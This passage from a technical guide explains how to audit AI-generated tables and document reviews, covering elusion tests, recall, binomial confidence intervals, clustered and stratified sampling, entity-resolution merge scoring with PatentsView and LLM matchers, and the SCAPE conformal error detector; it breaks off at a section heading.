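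Under Gilbert's order, a recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but it is not a pass mark. The reviewers must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the other side already has. An audit of a table should include the same check, because a table of contracts with 98% recall is still a poor one if the missing 2% includes the largest contracts.

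### The elusion test

Many parties have sampled only the unread pile. This is an *elusion test*, and the *elusion rate* is the share of discarded documents that are responsive. It leads to a quick estimate of recall:

estimated missed = discarded documents × elusion rate

recall = found ÷ (found + estimated missed)

In the example, 40 of the 2,000 sampled documents were responsive, so the elusion rate is 2% and the estimate of missed documents is 80,000. Recall is 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%, compared with the earlier figure of 37% for the same review. The quick method assumes that people made no mistakes, so it counts all 250,000 documents they marked responsive as found and ignores the 750,000 they rejected.

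O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues compared the two methods on a real review in 2024. ACEDS lists five of their results in which the elusion test gave a recall estimate 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the other method did. In the worst case it gave 91% instead of 55%.

A June 2026 experiment at the law firm Redgrave produced another gap of 36 points. *Results Are In*, by lead researcher Keeling, describes two reviews of about 45,000 documents concerning opioid marketing. In one, a team of 24 people worked with TAR software for 1,123 hours. In the other, the generative AI tool Relativity aiR made the decisions, with 18 hours of a lawyer's time. An expert who couldn't see either set of decisions then reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection.

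The team's elusion test had found no responsive documents among the software's discards, so the software reported 100% recall. The expert estimated recall at 64% from a sample. Most of the lost documents were ones that people had opened and wrongly rejected, which an elusion test never samples. Neil Cameron, a legal technology analyst, concludes that validation must cover people and software together. In *Gen AI TAR*, he also faults the experiment's answer key.

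The AI tool's recall was 88%. Keeling published this summary on the website of the tool's maker. Both recall figures are rough because only 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents were responsive. The team found 47 of those 73, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 75%.

When an AI tool makes every decision, all the documents it missed are in the discarded pile, so an elusion test can sample them. But the quick formula still overstates recall if the tool flags many documents that aren't responsive. Only 29% of the documents Relativity aiR flagged were responsive, so it must have flagged about 220 documents in the sample to find the 64 responsive ones. It missed nine. Counting all 220 as responsive would give a recall of 220 ÷ 229, or 96%.

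Software settings can hide the same problem. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a help page for the company's older TAR product, describes a test called "Elusion with Recall" that samples all documents. Reviewers then code only the sampled documents that have no decision yet, so earlier human mistakes stay in the calculation. Sampling the whole collection exposes those mistakes only if reviewers carefully recheck the documents that were already coded.

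### Courts and generative AI

Judges have become wary of relying on elusion tests alone. In April 2025 Express Scripts, a drug-benefit company, proposed a validation sample that left out documents its staff had already double-checked. The judge ordered it to follow the Broiler Chicken protocol and draw the sample from all the documents, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). The judge accepted the company's commitment to aim for recall of at least 70%.

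There is less agreement about generative AI. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in June 2026, LinkedIn used Relativity aiR to make the final decisions, and people checked samples of each kind of decision. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the elusion estimates because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn handed over. But an elusion estimate is one of the few ways to find such a deficiency. The ruling binds no other court, and two days later another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive.

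LinkedIn had also narrowed the collection with 25 search terms before the AI reviewed it. An audit of the AI's decisions can't find documents that the search terms removed. ACEDS calculates that if search terms keep 50% of the responsive documents and the review finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%. The Broiler Chicken protocol has the same gap, because it assumes someone has already established that the collection is complete.

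The most demanding rules so far come from an agreement between Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, and authors who are suing over the training of its language models. A court approved the protocol in July 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party that uses AI must disclose its prompts and sample the documents that the AI excluded, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of ±2%. The parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%. If the rate is higher, they must discuss corrective measures, according to discovery lawyer Twigger's podcast *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*.

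The standard formula for the sample size is:

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the expected rate, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If p is set to 50%, the most cautious value, a margin of ±2 percentage points requires 2,401 documents and a margin of ±5 points requires 385. At an elusion rate near 3%, a sample of 2,401 has a margin of about ±0.7 points instead of ±2.

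Twigger calls the 3% limit aggressive, but that depends on how rare responsive documents are. If they make up 2% of a collection, a party could discard every document and still meet the limit, with an elusion rate of 2% and a recall of zero. The human team in the Redgrave experiment had an overall elusion rate of 3% and missed about a third of the responsive documents. The Cerebras protocol guards against this by also requiring the parties to report recall.

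### Three hundred checks in each direction

The same methods work on any table. The example table from the first section has 10,000 rows, 150 of them invented, and its source has 10,000 items, 150 of them missing from the table. An auditor who doesn't know how many records are invented or missing could check 300 random rows against the source to look for invented records, and 300 random source items against the table to look for missing ones. At three minutes each, the 600 checks would take 30 hours.

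expected invented rows in the sample = 300 × 1.5% = 4.5

chance of finding none = 0.985³⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The figures for dropped items are the same, so an audit of this size will almost certainly reveal that the table has both kinds of error. It is much worse at estimating how many errors there are. About 97% of the time, the auditor would find between one and nine invented rows, and scaling up those counts gives estimates from 33 to 300.

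A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. If the auditor finds four invented rows, the best single estimate is 4 ÷ 300, or 1.3%. The *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, adds a range by asking two questions:

- How low could the true rate be before finding four or more became a 2.5% chance? The answer is 0.36%.
- How high could it be before finding four or fewer became a 2.5% chance? The answer is 3.4%.

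So the table probably has between 36 and 338 invented rows. Over many audits, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. For x errors in n checks, a spreadsheet gives the lower limit with BETA.INV(0.025, x, n−x+1) and the upper limit with BETA.INV(0.975, x+1, n−x). The usual "plus or minus" formula is unreliable for rare errors. When the auditor finds no errors, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the whole table is certain to be free of errors.

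If the source has no list of items to draw from, the auditor can run an elusion test on the passages that no record quotes. Suppose there are 20,000 such passages, and a random sample of 400 includes three that should have produced a record. That suggests 20,000 × 3 ÷ 400 = 150 dropped records. If the table has 9,850 correct rows, estimated recall is 9,850 ÷ 10,000, or 98.5%. The exact interval for three in 400 runs from about 31 to 435 dropped records, so recall could be from about 96% to 99.7%. This range doesn't account for uncertainty about the number of correct rows.

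Correcting the four invented rows leaves the other 146 in the table. The auditor has to find out what caused them, rerun the extraction, and draw a new sample, because reusing the old one would overstate the table's accuracy. The same applies to prompts. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that in generative AI review, lawyers typically refine a prompt until its decisions on a set of test documents agree well enough with people's. A prompt refined on those documents will probably do worse on others, so the final audit needs documents that weren't used to refine it.

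### When the sample has no errors

Even if all 300 sampled rows are correct, the rest of the table may still contain invented ones. Under the *rule of three*, if n checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 300 checks, this limit is 1%, or 100 records in 10,000.

The rule comes from asking which error rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

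(1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05

rate ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3

The exact binomial interval gives a slightly higher limit, 1.2%, because it leaves only a 2.5% chance at each end. Either limit is reasonable, as long as the auditor says which one they used.

Finding one invented row in a sample of 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss a single error as a fluke and report the sample as clean.

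Lowering the limit to a handful of records takes far more checks. The table below shows how many rows an auditor must check, without finding an error, to rule out a given number of errors among 10,000 rows. The calculation accounts for the number of unchecked rows shrinking with each check.

| Number of errors to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 294 | 15 hours |
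| 50 or more | 581 | 29 hours |
| 10 or more | 2,588 | 129 hours |
| 5 or more | 4,507 | 225 hours |
| 1 or more | 9,500 | 475 hours |

The user has to sample about a quarter of the table to rule out ten errors, and 95% of it to rule out even one. A sample can't show that a table has no errors. If a single invented record would do serious harm, the user needs a check that covers every record, such as a comparison of identifiers.

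A random sample can also miss rare errors. If only ten of the 10,000 rows are invented, 300 random checks have a 26% chance of finding any of them. An auditor who finds none can still truthfully report that the error rate is probably below 1%, which may be all the user needs to know.

### Errors that come in clumps

A model's errors often cluster, because one cause affects a whole file or batch. For example, the timestamps that Llama 3.1 8B invented from the thermodynamics lectures filled entire files. Clustering doesn't make a simple random sample of rows less reliable, since every row still has the same chance of selection, but it matters a great deal when the auditor picks whole files to save time.

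Imagine that the 10,000 rows come from 200 files with 50 rows each, and that all 150 invented rows come from three of the files. An auditor who picks six files at random and checks every row in them also makes 300 checks. The chance that none of the three bad files is among the six is:

(194 ÷ 200) × (193 ÷ 199) × (192 ÷ 198) ≈ 91%

So this audit will usually find nothing, while an audit of 300 separately chosen rows would find nothing only 1% of the time. The rule of three doesn't apply to the 300 clean rows, because the audit made only six independent checks. Six clean files support only 95% confidence that no more than about 39% of files are bad.

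Most clumping is less extreme, and statisticians adjust for it by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of rows checked per file, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the rows in a file are. A ρ of 0 means they are no more alike than any other rows, and 1 means they are identical. With 50 rows per file and a ρ of 0.1, 300 checks give as much information as about 51 independent checks, so the rule of three gives a limit of about 6% instead of 1%.

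Spreading the checks across more files is better. Checking two rows from each of 150 random files also makes 300 checks and would miss all three bad files only 1.5% of the time, though it requires opening 150 files instead of six.

Omission audits of free text usually produce clustered samples, because the auditor has to choose random pages and list everything on each page that deserves a record. Sampling many short passages is therefore better than sampling a few long chapters.

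### Sampling by batch or source type

When the auditor knows in advance where the data varies, stratified sampling ensures that records from every part are checked. The auditor can divide the files by source type, such as typed and handwritten contracts, or by the batches in which the model processed them.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 rows come from handwritten pages and the rest from typed ones. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 15 handwritten rows. The auditor instead takes 150 from each group and finds 30 errors in the handwritten rows and one in the typed rows.

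handwritten: 500 × 30 ÷ 150 = 100 errors

typed: 9,500 × 1 ÷ 150 ≈ 63 errors

The total is about 163 errors, or 1.6%. Dividing the 31 errors by the 300 checks would give 10.3%, which is too high because handwritten rows make up half of the sample but only a twentieth of the table. The separate rates are probably more useful than the total. A fifth of the handwritten rows are wrong, and there are few enough handwritten rows for a person to check them all.

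The auditor must define the groups using only what they know before seeing any results. The estimate must exclude any suspicious rows the auditor adds by hand.

### When the checker is wrong

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor catches every error and never mistakes a correct decision for an error. The expert in the Redgrave experiment was less reliable than that. After the blind review, Keeling and colleagues showed him 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had accepted, along with the AI's reasons. He changed his mind about ten. If the new decisions are right, he had missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. He may have missed more, because he did not look again at documents that both he and the AI had rejected.

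Cameron points out that the AI's fluent explanations may have persuaded the expert rather than corrected him. Nobody tested whether similar arguments could have changed his other decisions, and no second expert judged who was right. This is a good reason to hide the model's explanation from the checker until they have made a first decision.

Blind checking is harder with a table than with yes-or-no decisions, because the row itself shows the model's answer. One solution is to give the checker the source and the field name, and have them write down the value before comparing it with the table.

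If the auditor has measured the checker's error rates, for example with planted errors, a formula can correct the estimate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

A checker who catches 88% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of good rows would report about seven errors in 300 rows of the example table, four of them real. The observed rate is 2.3%, and the formula brings it back to 1.5%:

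(2.3 − 1) ÷ (88 − 1) ≈ 1.5%

As in the reference lookups, even a small false-alarm rate distorts the result when errors are rare. In the unread pile of four million documents, wrongly marking 1% of the documents as relevant would add about 40,000 to the estimate of what the review missed. A second person should recheck every reported error, which takes little time because there are so few. Missed errors are harder to correct, and they weaken a clean result. With the same 88% detection rate, 300 checks that find no errors put an upper limit of about 1.1% on the true error rate, instead of 1%.

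### Who draws the sample

The model that built the table should not choose the rows to audit. Every formula here depends on each row having a known chance of selection, which requires a random number generator. A model that writes out 300 "random" row numbers is generating text, so nothing guarantees that each row has an equal chance.

The list of source items for the omission audit also has to come from outside the model. If the model dropped a contract, a list it supplied would probably lack that contract too.

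The model shouldn't judge the sample on its own either. In the search for contradictions, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 30 of its 5,161 uncertain cases and judged about 77% to be real, but the figure was 26% according to the answer key. Chance can't plausibly explain such a wide gap. Either the 30 cases were unusual, Opus misjudged them, or the key was badly wrong, and an independent audit could have shown which.

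Courts sometimes give the other side a role for a similar reason. In a June 2025 order in litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, the court let Uber audit samples of the social media material that the plaintiffs' lawyers had sorted, as JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports. Most people with a table have no opponent to do this, but a colleague can follow a simple procedure:

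1. Save a final copy of the table, and number its rows. Do the same for the list of source items.
2. Decide how many to check and what counts as an error.
3. Draw the rows with a spreadsheet or a script, and write down the *seed*, the starting number that lets anyone reproduce the same draw.
4. Check every row drawn. If the source for one is missing or illegible, record it as unresolved instead of swapping it for an easier row.
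5. Report the first sample, even if the result is disappointing.

A model can write the script, since a person can run it on the saved copy and check that it gives every row the same chance of being picked. Saving the table first matters because anyone who knows which 300 rows an auditor will check can correct those and leave the other 9,700 as they were.

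## Patent inventor records: checking merges

Sampling single rows is a poor way to find merging errors, however carefully the auditor draws the sample. A row that combines two inventors who both sign as M. Chen looks right on its own, as did the row that combined the road builder's two contracts. If the table splits one M. Chen into two rows, each of those also looks right. To find either error, the auditor has to compare records with each other.

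A false merge removes a person from the table, while a *missed merge* leaves one person with two records. The second record looks like an extra person, even though the source supports both records.

PatentsView, a US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) database, is prone to both errors. American patents name their inventors but don't give them ID numbers. One inventor may appear under several spellings, and different inventors can share a name, so machine-learning algorithms group the patents by inventor and by owner. The grouped data extend to the end of 2025, according to USPTO's *PatentsView releases Q4 2025 data update* (2026).

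Some false merges were found only because a user knew the right answer. In 2018, Hegedus reported in a PatentsView forum post, *Error in Assignee Organization*, that a patent belonging to the solar company Alta Devices was listed under Analog Devices. Alta Devices was missing from the file of owners, although a USPTO search showed 66 patents for the company. The PatentsView team replied that its algorithm tended to "over-bucket" organization names and that a new version fixed the error. In 2022, ozgur reported in *Patents with incorrect assignee info* that more than 600 patents from Tennessee were listed under Iowa State University's research foundation.

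A list of the owner names printed on the patents but missing from the output would have included Alta Devices, along with many harmless spelling variants.

### Scoring a merge by its pairs

Suppose a model has to group five patent records that belong to two people:

| Record | Name on the patent | City | Subject | True inventor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria Chen | Boston | Batteries | Maria |
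| 2 | M. Chen | Boston | Batteries | Maria |
| 3 | Maria L. Chen | Austin | Batteries | Maria |
| 4 | M. Chen | Seattle | Antennas | Mark |
| 5 | Mark Chen | Seattle | Antennas | Mark |

Researchers call each group of records a *cluster* and usually score it by its pairs. A cluster of n records contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs.

pairwise precision = correct pairs ÷ all pairs that the output puts together

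pairwise recall = correct pairs ÷ all pairs that belong together

If the model puts all five records in one group, it creates ten pairs. Only four are correct: three among Maria's three records and one between Mark's two. Precision is 40% and recall is 100%.

Cluster-level measures look at whole groups instead:

cluster precision = groups that match a person exactly ÷ all groups in the output

cluster recall = groups that match a person exactly ÷ all people

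A third measure, *B-cubed*, scores each record by the share of its group that belongs to the same person (precision) and the share of that person's records that are in the group (recall). It averages the scores for each person, then across people.

The table compares the false merge with a missed merge, in which the model leaves record 3 on its own and groups the rest correctly.

| Measure | All five joined | Record 3 left out |
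|---|---|---|
| Pairwise precision | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 2 ÷ 2 = 100% |
| Pairwise recall | 4 ÷ 4 = 100% | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| Cluster precision | 0 ÷ 1 = 0% | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
| Cluster recall | 0 ÷ 2 = 0% | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| B-cubed precision | 50% | 100% |
| B-cubed recall | 100% | 78% |

Large groups dominate pairwise measures. An inventor with 100 patents accounts for 4,950 pairs, the same number that 4,950 inventors with two patents each account for together. Cluster measures give every inventor equal weight, but they count a group missing one patent out of 100 as a complete failure.

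Easy matches can also inflate a score. PatentsView's *Disambiguation Step 4* describes a company whose name appears 300 times in one spelling and a total of three times in two others. An algorithm that groups only the 300 identical names finds 99% of the records but only one of the three spellings. On one set of patent owners, PatentsView's late-2018 algorithm had a pairwise F1 of 0.991 when the team counted records, but 0.561 when it counted distinct spellings.

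### Why small tests look too good

A hundred records contain 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 records contain about 50 million. The number of possible wrong pairs grows with the square of the number of records, but the number of correct pairs grows only about as fast as the number of records. If an algorithm wrongly joins one pair in a million, it will probably make no mistakes in 100 records, about 50 in 10,000 records, and about 500,000 in a million records.

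Binette, York and colleagues (2022) showed in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* that testing a matching rule only on records from a sample of people can greatly overstate its precision. They applied a crude rule to 10,000 artificial records of names and birth dates, where its true pairwise precision was 52%. They then drew 200 records, gathered every record of the same people, and scored the rule on those records alone. Over 5,000 repetitions, the score was usually close to 100% and never below 80%.

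Testing only a sample of people can overstate an algorithm's precision, because a wrong pair involves two people and the error shows only if both are in the test. If a test includes 2% of the people, chosen at random, it will include 2% of the correct pairs but only 0.04% of the wrong ones (2% × 2%). An algorithm with a true precision of 52% would then score about 98%.

### Sampling whole people

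Binette and colleagues sampled people and looked at every record the algorithm had joined to them, including records outside the sample. Drawing random pairs from the full data doesn't solve the problem, because almost none of them match.

The sample consisted of 100 inventors, chosen by picking random names on patents granted since 1976. Two employees of the American Institutes for Research, which maintained PatentsView, worked separately on each inventor. Each started with the patents the algorithm had grouped under that inventor, removed any that belonged to someone else, and searched the database for missing ones.

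An inventor with 50 patents is 50 times as likely to be drawn as an inventor with one, so the estimate has to give each draw of that inventor a fiftieth of the weight. For each sampled inventor, let:

- w = 1 ÷ the inventor's number of patents
- a = pairs of the inventor's patents that the algorithm joined
- b = pairs that wrongly join the inventor's patents to somebody else's
- c = all pairs of the inventor's patents

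Then, adding up over the sample:

precision = sum of w × a ÷ sum of w × (a + b ÷ 2)

recall = sum of w × a ÷ sum of w × c

The formula halves b because each wrong pair involves two people and would otherwise count twice. In the five-record merge, a is 3 for Maria and 1 for Mark, and b is 6 for both. Including each person once with equal weight gives 4 ÷ (6 + 4), or 40%, as before. (The researchers also made a small correction for the bias that comes from dividing one estimate by another.)

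They applied the same approach to two older answer keys, with weights suited to how each had been collected:

| Answer key | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inventors, first employee | 88% | 95% |
| 100 inventors, second employee | 87% | 96% |
| Israeli inventors, patents to 1999 | 79% | 94% |
| 95 US inventors, patents to 2010 | 91% | 91% |

PatentsView had previously reported nearly perfect scores. At 88% precision, about one joined pair in eight combines patents by different people. With only 100 inventors, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 95%. The estimates may also be slightly too high, because the employees probably didn't find every error. The two employees' close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both started from the same groups.

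Recall was higher than precision in three of the four rows, which means the algorithm joined more pairs than it should have. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that used 400 sampled inventors, reports that PatentsView had aimed for the opposite balance. Shared names were a common cause of false merges, while missed merges often came from abbreviated middle names, hyphens, or swapped first and last names.

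The follow-up also tracked simple statistics that need no answer key, such as the average group size and the share of records grouped with at least one other. Both jumped around 2021, when PatentsView changed its algorithm. A user can compare these statistics on the same input records each time a model repeats a merge. A jump is a good reason to check the new version's merges, though it doesn't prove that the new version is worse.

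### Language models as matchers

Language models are good at judging whether two records describe the same thing. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested them on pairs of records that analysts had already judged, taken from sanctions lists and similar registers. One pair described two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Older matching software gave the pair a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum, although the men had different identity numbers and different fathers.

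*When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) used 2,194 pairs of product listings from two shops. Adding examples and advice about product codes to the prompt made the model miss more matches.

| Pairs | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions lists | Older software | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| Sanctions lists | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.6% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Products | Language model, plain prompt | 99.9% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
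| Products | Language model, examples and advice | 99.4% | 84.6% | 91.4% |

GPT-4o did best on the sanctions pairs, with an F1 of 99.0%. But 77% of those pairs were matches, so answering "yes" every time would have given an F1 of 87%. A third of the pairs were matches that software had added automatically after analysts merged related records.

The DeepSeek model's figures imply that it wrongly matched about 5% of the non-matching pairs. At the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 70% if only one pair in ten were a match. The records in this test's non-matching pairs were unusually similar, so ordinary non-matches might cause fewer errors.

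Cost is another limit. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, put the price of using a leading language model at about $450 per million pairs. Comparing every pair in 10,000 records would cost about $22,500. A smaller model they trained on the language model's answers cost $12 per million pairs, or about $600 for the same job.

Most systems therefore begin with *blocking*, which selects pairs that look similar enough to be worth comparing. Blocking can itself cause missed merges, because the matcher cannot recover a pair that blocking leaves out. On a collection of 194,000 music records, a single search method missed 2.3% of the true pairs.

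### One wrong link can join two groups

Software can match pairs of records accurately and still group them wrongly. Pavani and colleagues give the example of two records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. A third record has the same name but no address or phone number, so a matcher may reasonably link it to both. If the software is set to treat all records linked to the same record as matches, it merges the Portland and Seattle records without comparing them.

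This assumption reduced pairwise F1 from 0.540 to zero on the music records, and from 0.667 to 0.002 on a set of five million records. To prevent this, Pavani and colleagues compare up to three typical records from each group before joining two groups, and stop if any pair conflicts. This restored F1 to 0.667 on the five million records, but raised it to only 0.277 on the music records, where the matcher had already made too many mistakes.

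Fixed rules can also block a merge when two records have different values for an identifier, such as a phone number. On a set of restaurant records, these rules raised the share of records that belonged with the rest of their group from 53% to 84%.

Language models can also become less strict as a group of records grows. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, gave models one or more records of a French company and asked whether another record belonged to it. When the other record came from a different company with a similar name, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted it 0.5% of the time after seeing one record and 24.5% after seeing 16. Its acceptance of genuine matches also rose, from 11% to 71%. Six open-weight models also became less strict, but only slightly better at telling the companies apart.

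One false merge made another more likely. When a group of four records included one from the wrong company, Qwen2.5-32B accepted a second record from that company 55% of the time, compared with 31% for a clean group. The growth effect did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a full address was usually enough to identify a company. It also disappeared when the researchers asked models to sort a whole set of records at once, as in *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), but the models then missed more matches.

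Han and colleagues had the most success when they required higher confidence before a record could join a group, using examples with known answers to set the threshold. Asking the same model to recheck existing groups added cost and did not improve F1.

### Accounting for every identifier

The safeguards for a merge don't depend on the kind of model. OCLC, which runs the shared library catalogue WorldCat, has used machine learning to remove about 5.4 million duplicate records for printed books, though that number doesn't show how many merges were wrong. OCLC's *Implementing AI to further scale and accelerate WorldCat de-duplication* says that more than 300 users reviewed about 34,000 duplicates to help with the work. For an improved model in 2025, OCLC planned to merge 500,000 pairs and then pause to evaluate the results. Rajapatirana (2025) explains in *Scaling de-duplication in WorldCat*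 that OCLC leaves rare materials out of AI merging.

When OCLC merges records, the surviving record keeps the control numbers of the deleted ones in a separate field, so anyone with an old number can find the merged record. Users can trace any merge the same way if they have a two-column list of each original identifier and the group it joined.

Every input identifier should appear in that list exactly once. A spreadsheet can find identifiers that are missing, repeated or not in the input.

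This test shows that the merge lost no records, but not that the groups are right, since it would pass even if the model put all 10,000 records in one group. It is also safer to have the model return only the list of identifiers and groups and let a program build the merged records, because then the model doesn't retype any values.

### Undoing a merge

To make a merge reversible, the user should keep the original records unchanged and log which identifiers were joined, when, by which model and on what evidence. If the merged record shows only one address, the user must keep the others elsewhere. OpenSanctions, which supplied the sanctions data, logs each decision so analysts can revisit it, and WorldCat staff can view a merged record's history and recover the originals.

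Recovering a wrongly merged record doesn't automatically correct copies elsewhere. Orbis Cascade Alliance's *Bibliographic Records with Multiple OCLC Numbers*, guidance for a group of libraries, warns that a recovered WorldCat record looks no different from any other and that OCLC has no public list of recovered records. A library that copied the merged version may never learn that it was wrong. Anyone who shares merged data should therefore publish the affected identifiers whenever they reverse a merge.

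### Starting with the largest groups

When a model wrongly joins two groups, the number of wrong pairs is the size of one group multiplied by the size of the other. Joining two inventors with one patent each creates one wrong pair, while joining two with 50 patents each creates 2,500. Sorting groups by size puts the most damaging false merges near the top, along with some inventors who really have hundreds of patents.

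A reviewer can look for wrong merges by checking each group for conflicts, such as two identity numbers, unrelated subjects or distant cities in the same month. A large group that depends on one sparse record, like the Sakura Sushi record without an address, also deserves a close look. The reviewer should compare the records themselves, since asking the same model again did not help in Han and colleagues' test.

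Missed merges leave groups too small, so they rarely appear at the top of this list. To find them, the reviewer can search for similar names across groups, starting with records the model left ungrouped. If the model never compared the records, Pavani and colleagues recommend fixing the blocking step. Making the matcher more lenient would not recover those pairs, and it would cause more false merges elsewhere.

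## Tables built from text: choosing which records a person checks

A reviewer can start with the largest merged groups instead of sampling at random. Choosing where to look also helps with a table that a model has extracted from text. A random sample of rows can estimate the error rate, but it leaves most of the errors in place. To repair the table, the reviewer needs a way to find the rows most likely to be wrong.

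*Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ReDD, a system that answers a question about a collection of documents by turning the relevant parts into tables. It flags doubtful values for a person to check.

### From a question to a table

One example question is what it costs, on average, to treat each disease at each hospital in New York. Answering it requires connecting a passage that records a patient's admission to Central Hospital with another that gives the hospital's location.

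ReDD's first stage finds a schema for the question. GPT-5 reads the passages in order and drafts tables and fields for everything notable. On a second reading, it keeps what the question requires and adds anything missing. Here the result is a table of treatments (disease, hospital, cost and date) and a table of hospitals (name and location). Across 153 test questions, the first reading alone omitted an essential field for two questions, and the second alone for 12. Using both left one failure, which a repair step fixed.

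In the second stage, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, assigns each passage to a table and extracts a value for each field. It processes one passage at a time, so it can't use a later passage to correct an earlier mistake.

### Flagging values from the model's internal states

ReDD's error detector, SCAPE, uses the model's *internal states*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. These numbers carry some information about whether an answer is correct. The detector works in four steps:

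1. A person marks 50 extracted entries as right or wrong. Small programs called *classifiers*, one per layer, learn from these to estimate the probability that a value is wrong.
2. A person marks another 150 entries for calibration. SCAPE uses some of them to sort the classifiers' outputs into groups of similar patterns, called cells.
3. It uses the rest to rank the cells by how well they separate right values from wrong ones, and keeps enough of the best cells to cover a chosen share of the examples.
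4. For each new value, it tests whether the labels "right" and "wrong" fit the chosen cells. It flags the value if "wrong" fits, even if "right" fits too.

A variant, SCAPE-Hyb, also measures how far the layers' estimates differ from one another, since the layers tend to disagree more about wrong values.

SCAPE can't run on models that companies offer only through an online service, because those services don't normally reveal internal states.

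### A calibration with nine errors

The principle is easier to see with a single error score from 0 to 1. Suppose a person checks 150 random records and finds nine wrong ones, with these scores:

0.97, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.41, 0.12

Let α be the share of errors the user is willing to miss, and n the number of labelled errors. The cutoff has to include:

(1 − α) × (n + 1) labelled errors, rounded up

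For α = 20%, this gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth-highest score, 0.41. A tenth error from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among these nine scores, and eight of its ten possible positions are above 0.41. Statisticians call this approach *conformal prediction*.

Suppose eight of the 141 correct records also score at least 0.41. In a table of 10,000 records with 600 errors, the cutoff would flag about 480 errors and 530 correct records. At three minutes each, reviewing the flagged records would take about 50 hours, and about 120 errors would remain in the unflagged records. Checking the same number of records at random would find about 60 errors.

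The 80% is an average over many possible calibration samples. With only nine labelled errors, this cutoff could plausibly catch between 57% and 96% of the errors.

### What SCAPE guarantees

SCAPE's theorem guarantees that it flags a wrong value with probability at least 1 − α if that value is *exchangeable* with the labelled calibration examples, meaning that shuffling it in with them would leave no statistical sign of which was new. The theorem doesn't limit how many correct values SCAPE flags or guarantee that the reviewer will fix the wrong ones.

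As written, the procedure does not ensure that SCAPE catches 85% of errors when α = 15%. The proof, in an earlier version of the paper (*Relational Deep Dive* (2025)), assumes that the chosen cells cover enough of the labelled *errors*, but the procedure counts all labelled examples, right and wrong. With 100 examples, six of them wrong, it needs to cover 86 and could meet that target with 86 correct ones. A user who wants the 85% guarantee should calibrate on the errors alone, as in the example above.

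### Errors before and after review

Chao and colleagues tested ReDD on five collections with α = 15%. GPT-5 had written the Spider and Bird documents from existing database rows, which may make them easier to turn back into tables. The last column below shows the reduction in errors.

| Collection | Questions | Wrong or missing values before | After review with SCAPE-Hyb | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
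| Spider | 86 | 6.2% | 1.0% | 84% |
| Bird | 36 | 8.3% | 1.2% | 86% |
| Galois (from an earlier database study) | 10 | 7.4% | 1.2% | 84% |
| FDA (filings for medical devices) | 6 | 9.2% | 1.7% | 82% |
| CUAD (legal contracts) | 15 | 18.7% | 2.1% | 89% |

SCAPE-Hyb came close to removing 85% of errors everywhere, despite the gap in the proof. Plain SCAPE removed only 59% on the contracts.

The paper's headline claim is that errors fell from up to 30% to below 1%. The 30% is the share of rows with an error on the hardest material, while the table counts individual values. At these settings, 1.0% to 2.1% of values were still wrong, and the share of rows with an error was probably higher.

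Getting well below 1% took much more review. These are the results for Spider:

| Errors the user is willing to miss (α) | Data reviewed | Values correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 9.2% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 31% | 99.8% |

For a table of 10,000 rows, the last two settings would mean about 920 and 3,100 checks, or 46 and 155 hours. (The true workload on Spider is unclear. Chao and colleagues report 608 unnecessary reviews at the strictest setting, which is more than 31% of the average 1,733 rows, so the two figures can't be counting the same thing.)

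The user also has to label 200 entries for each new question. A committee of stronger models can label them instead, which changed final accuracy by less than one percentage point. But if the whole committee misses an error, the calibration treats it as a correct value.

The corrections raised the share of Spider questions that ReDD answered correctly from 11.6% to 98.8%. The share was so low before review because one wrong value can make an average wrong.

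### What breaks the guarantee
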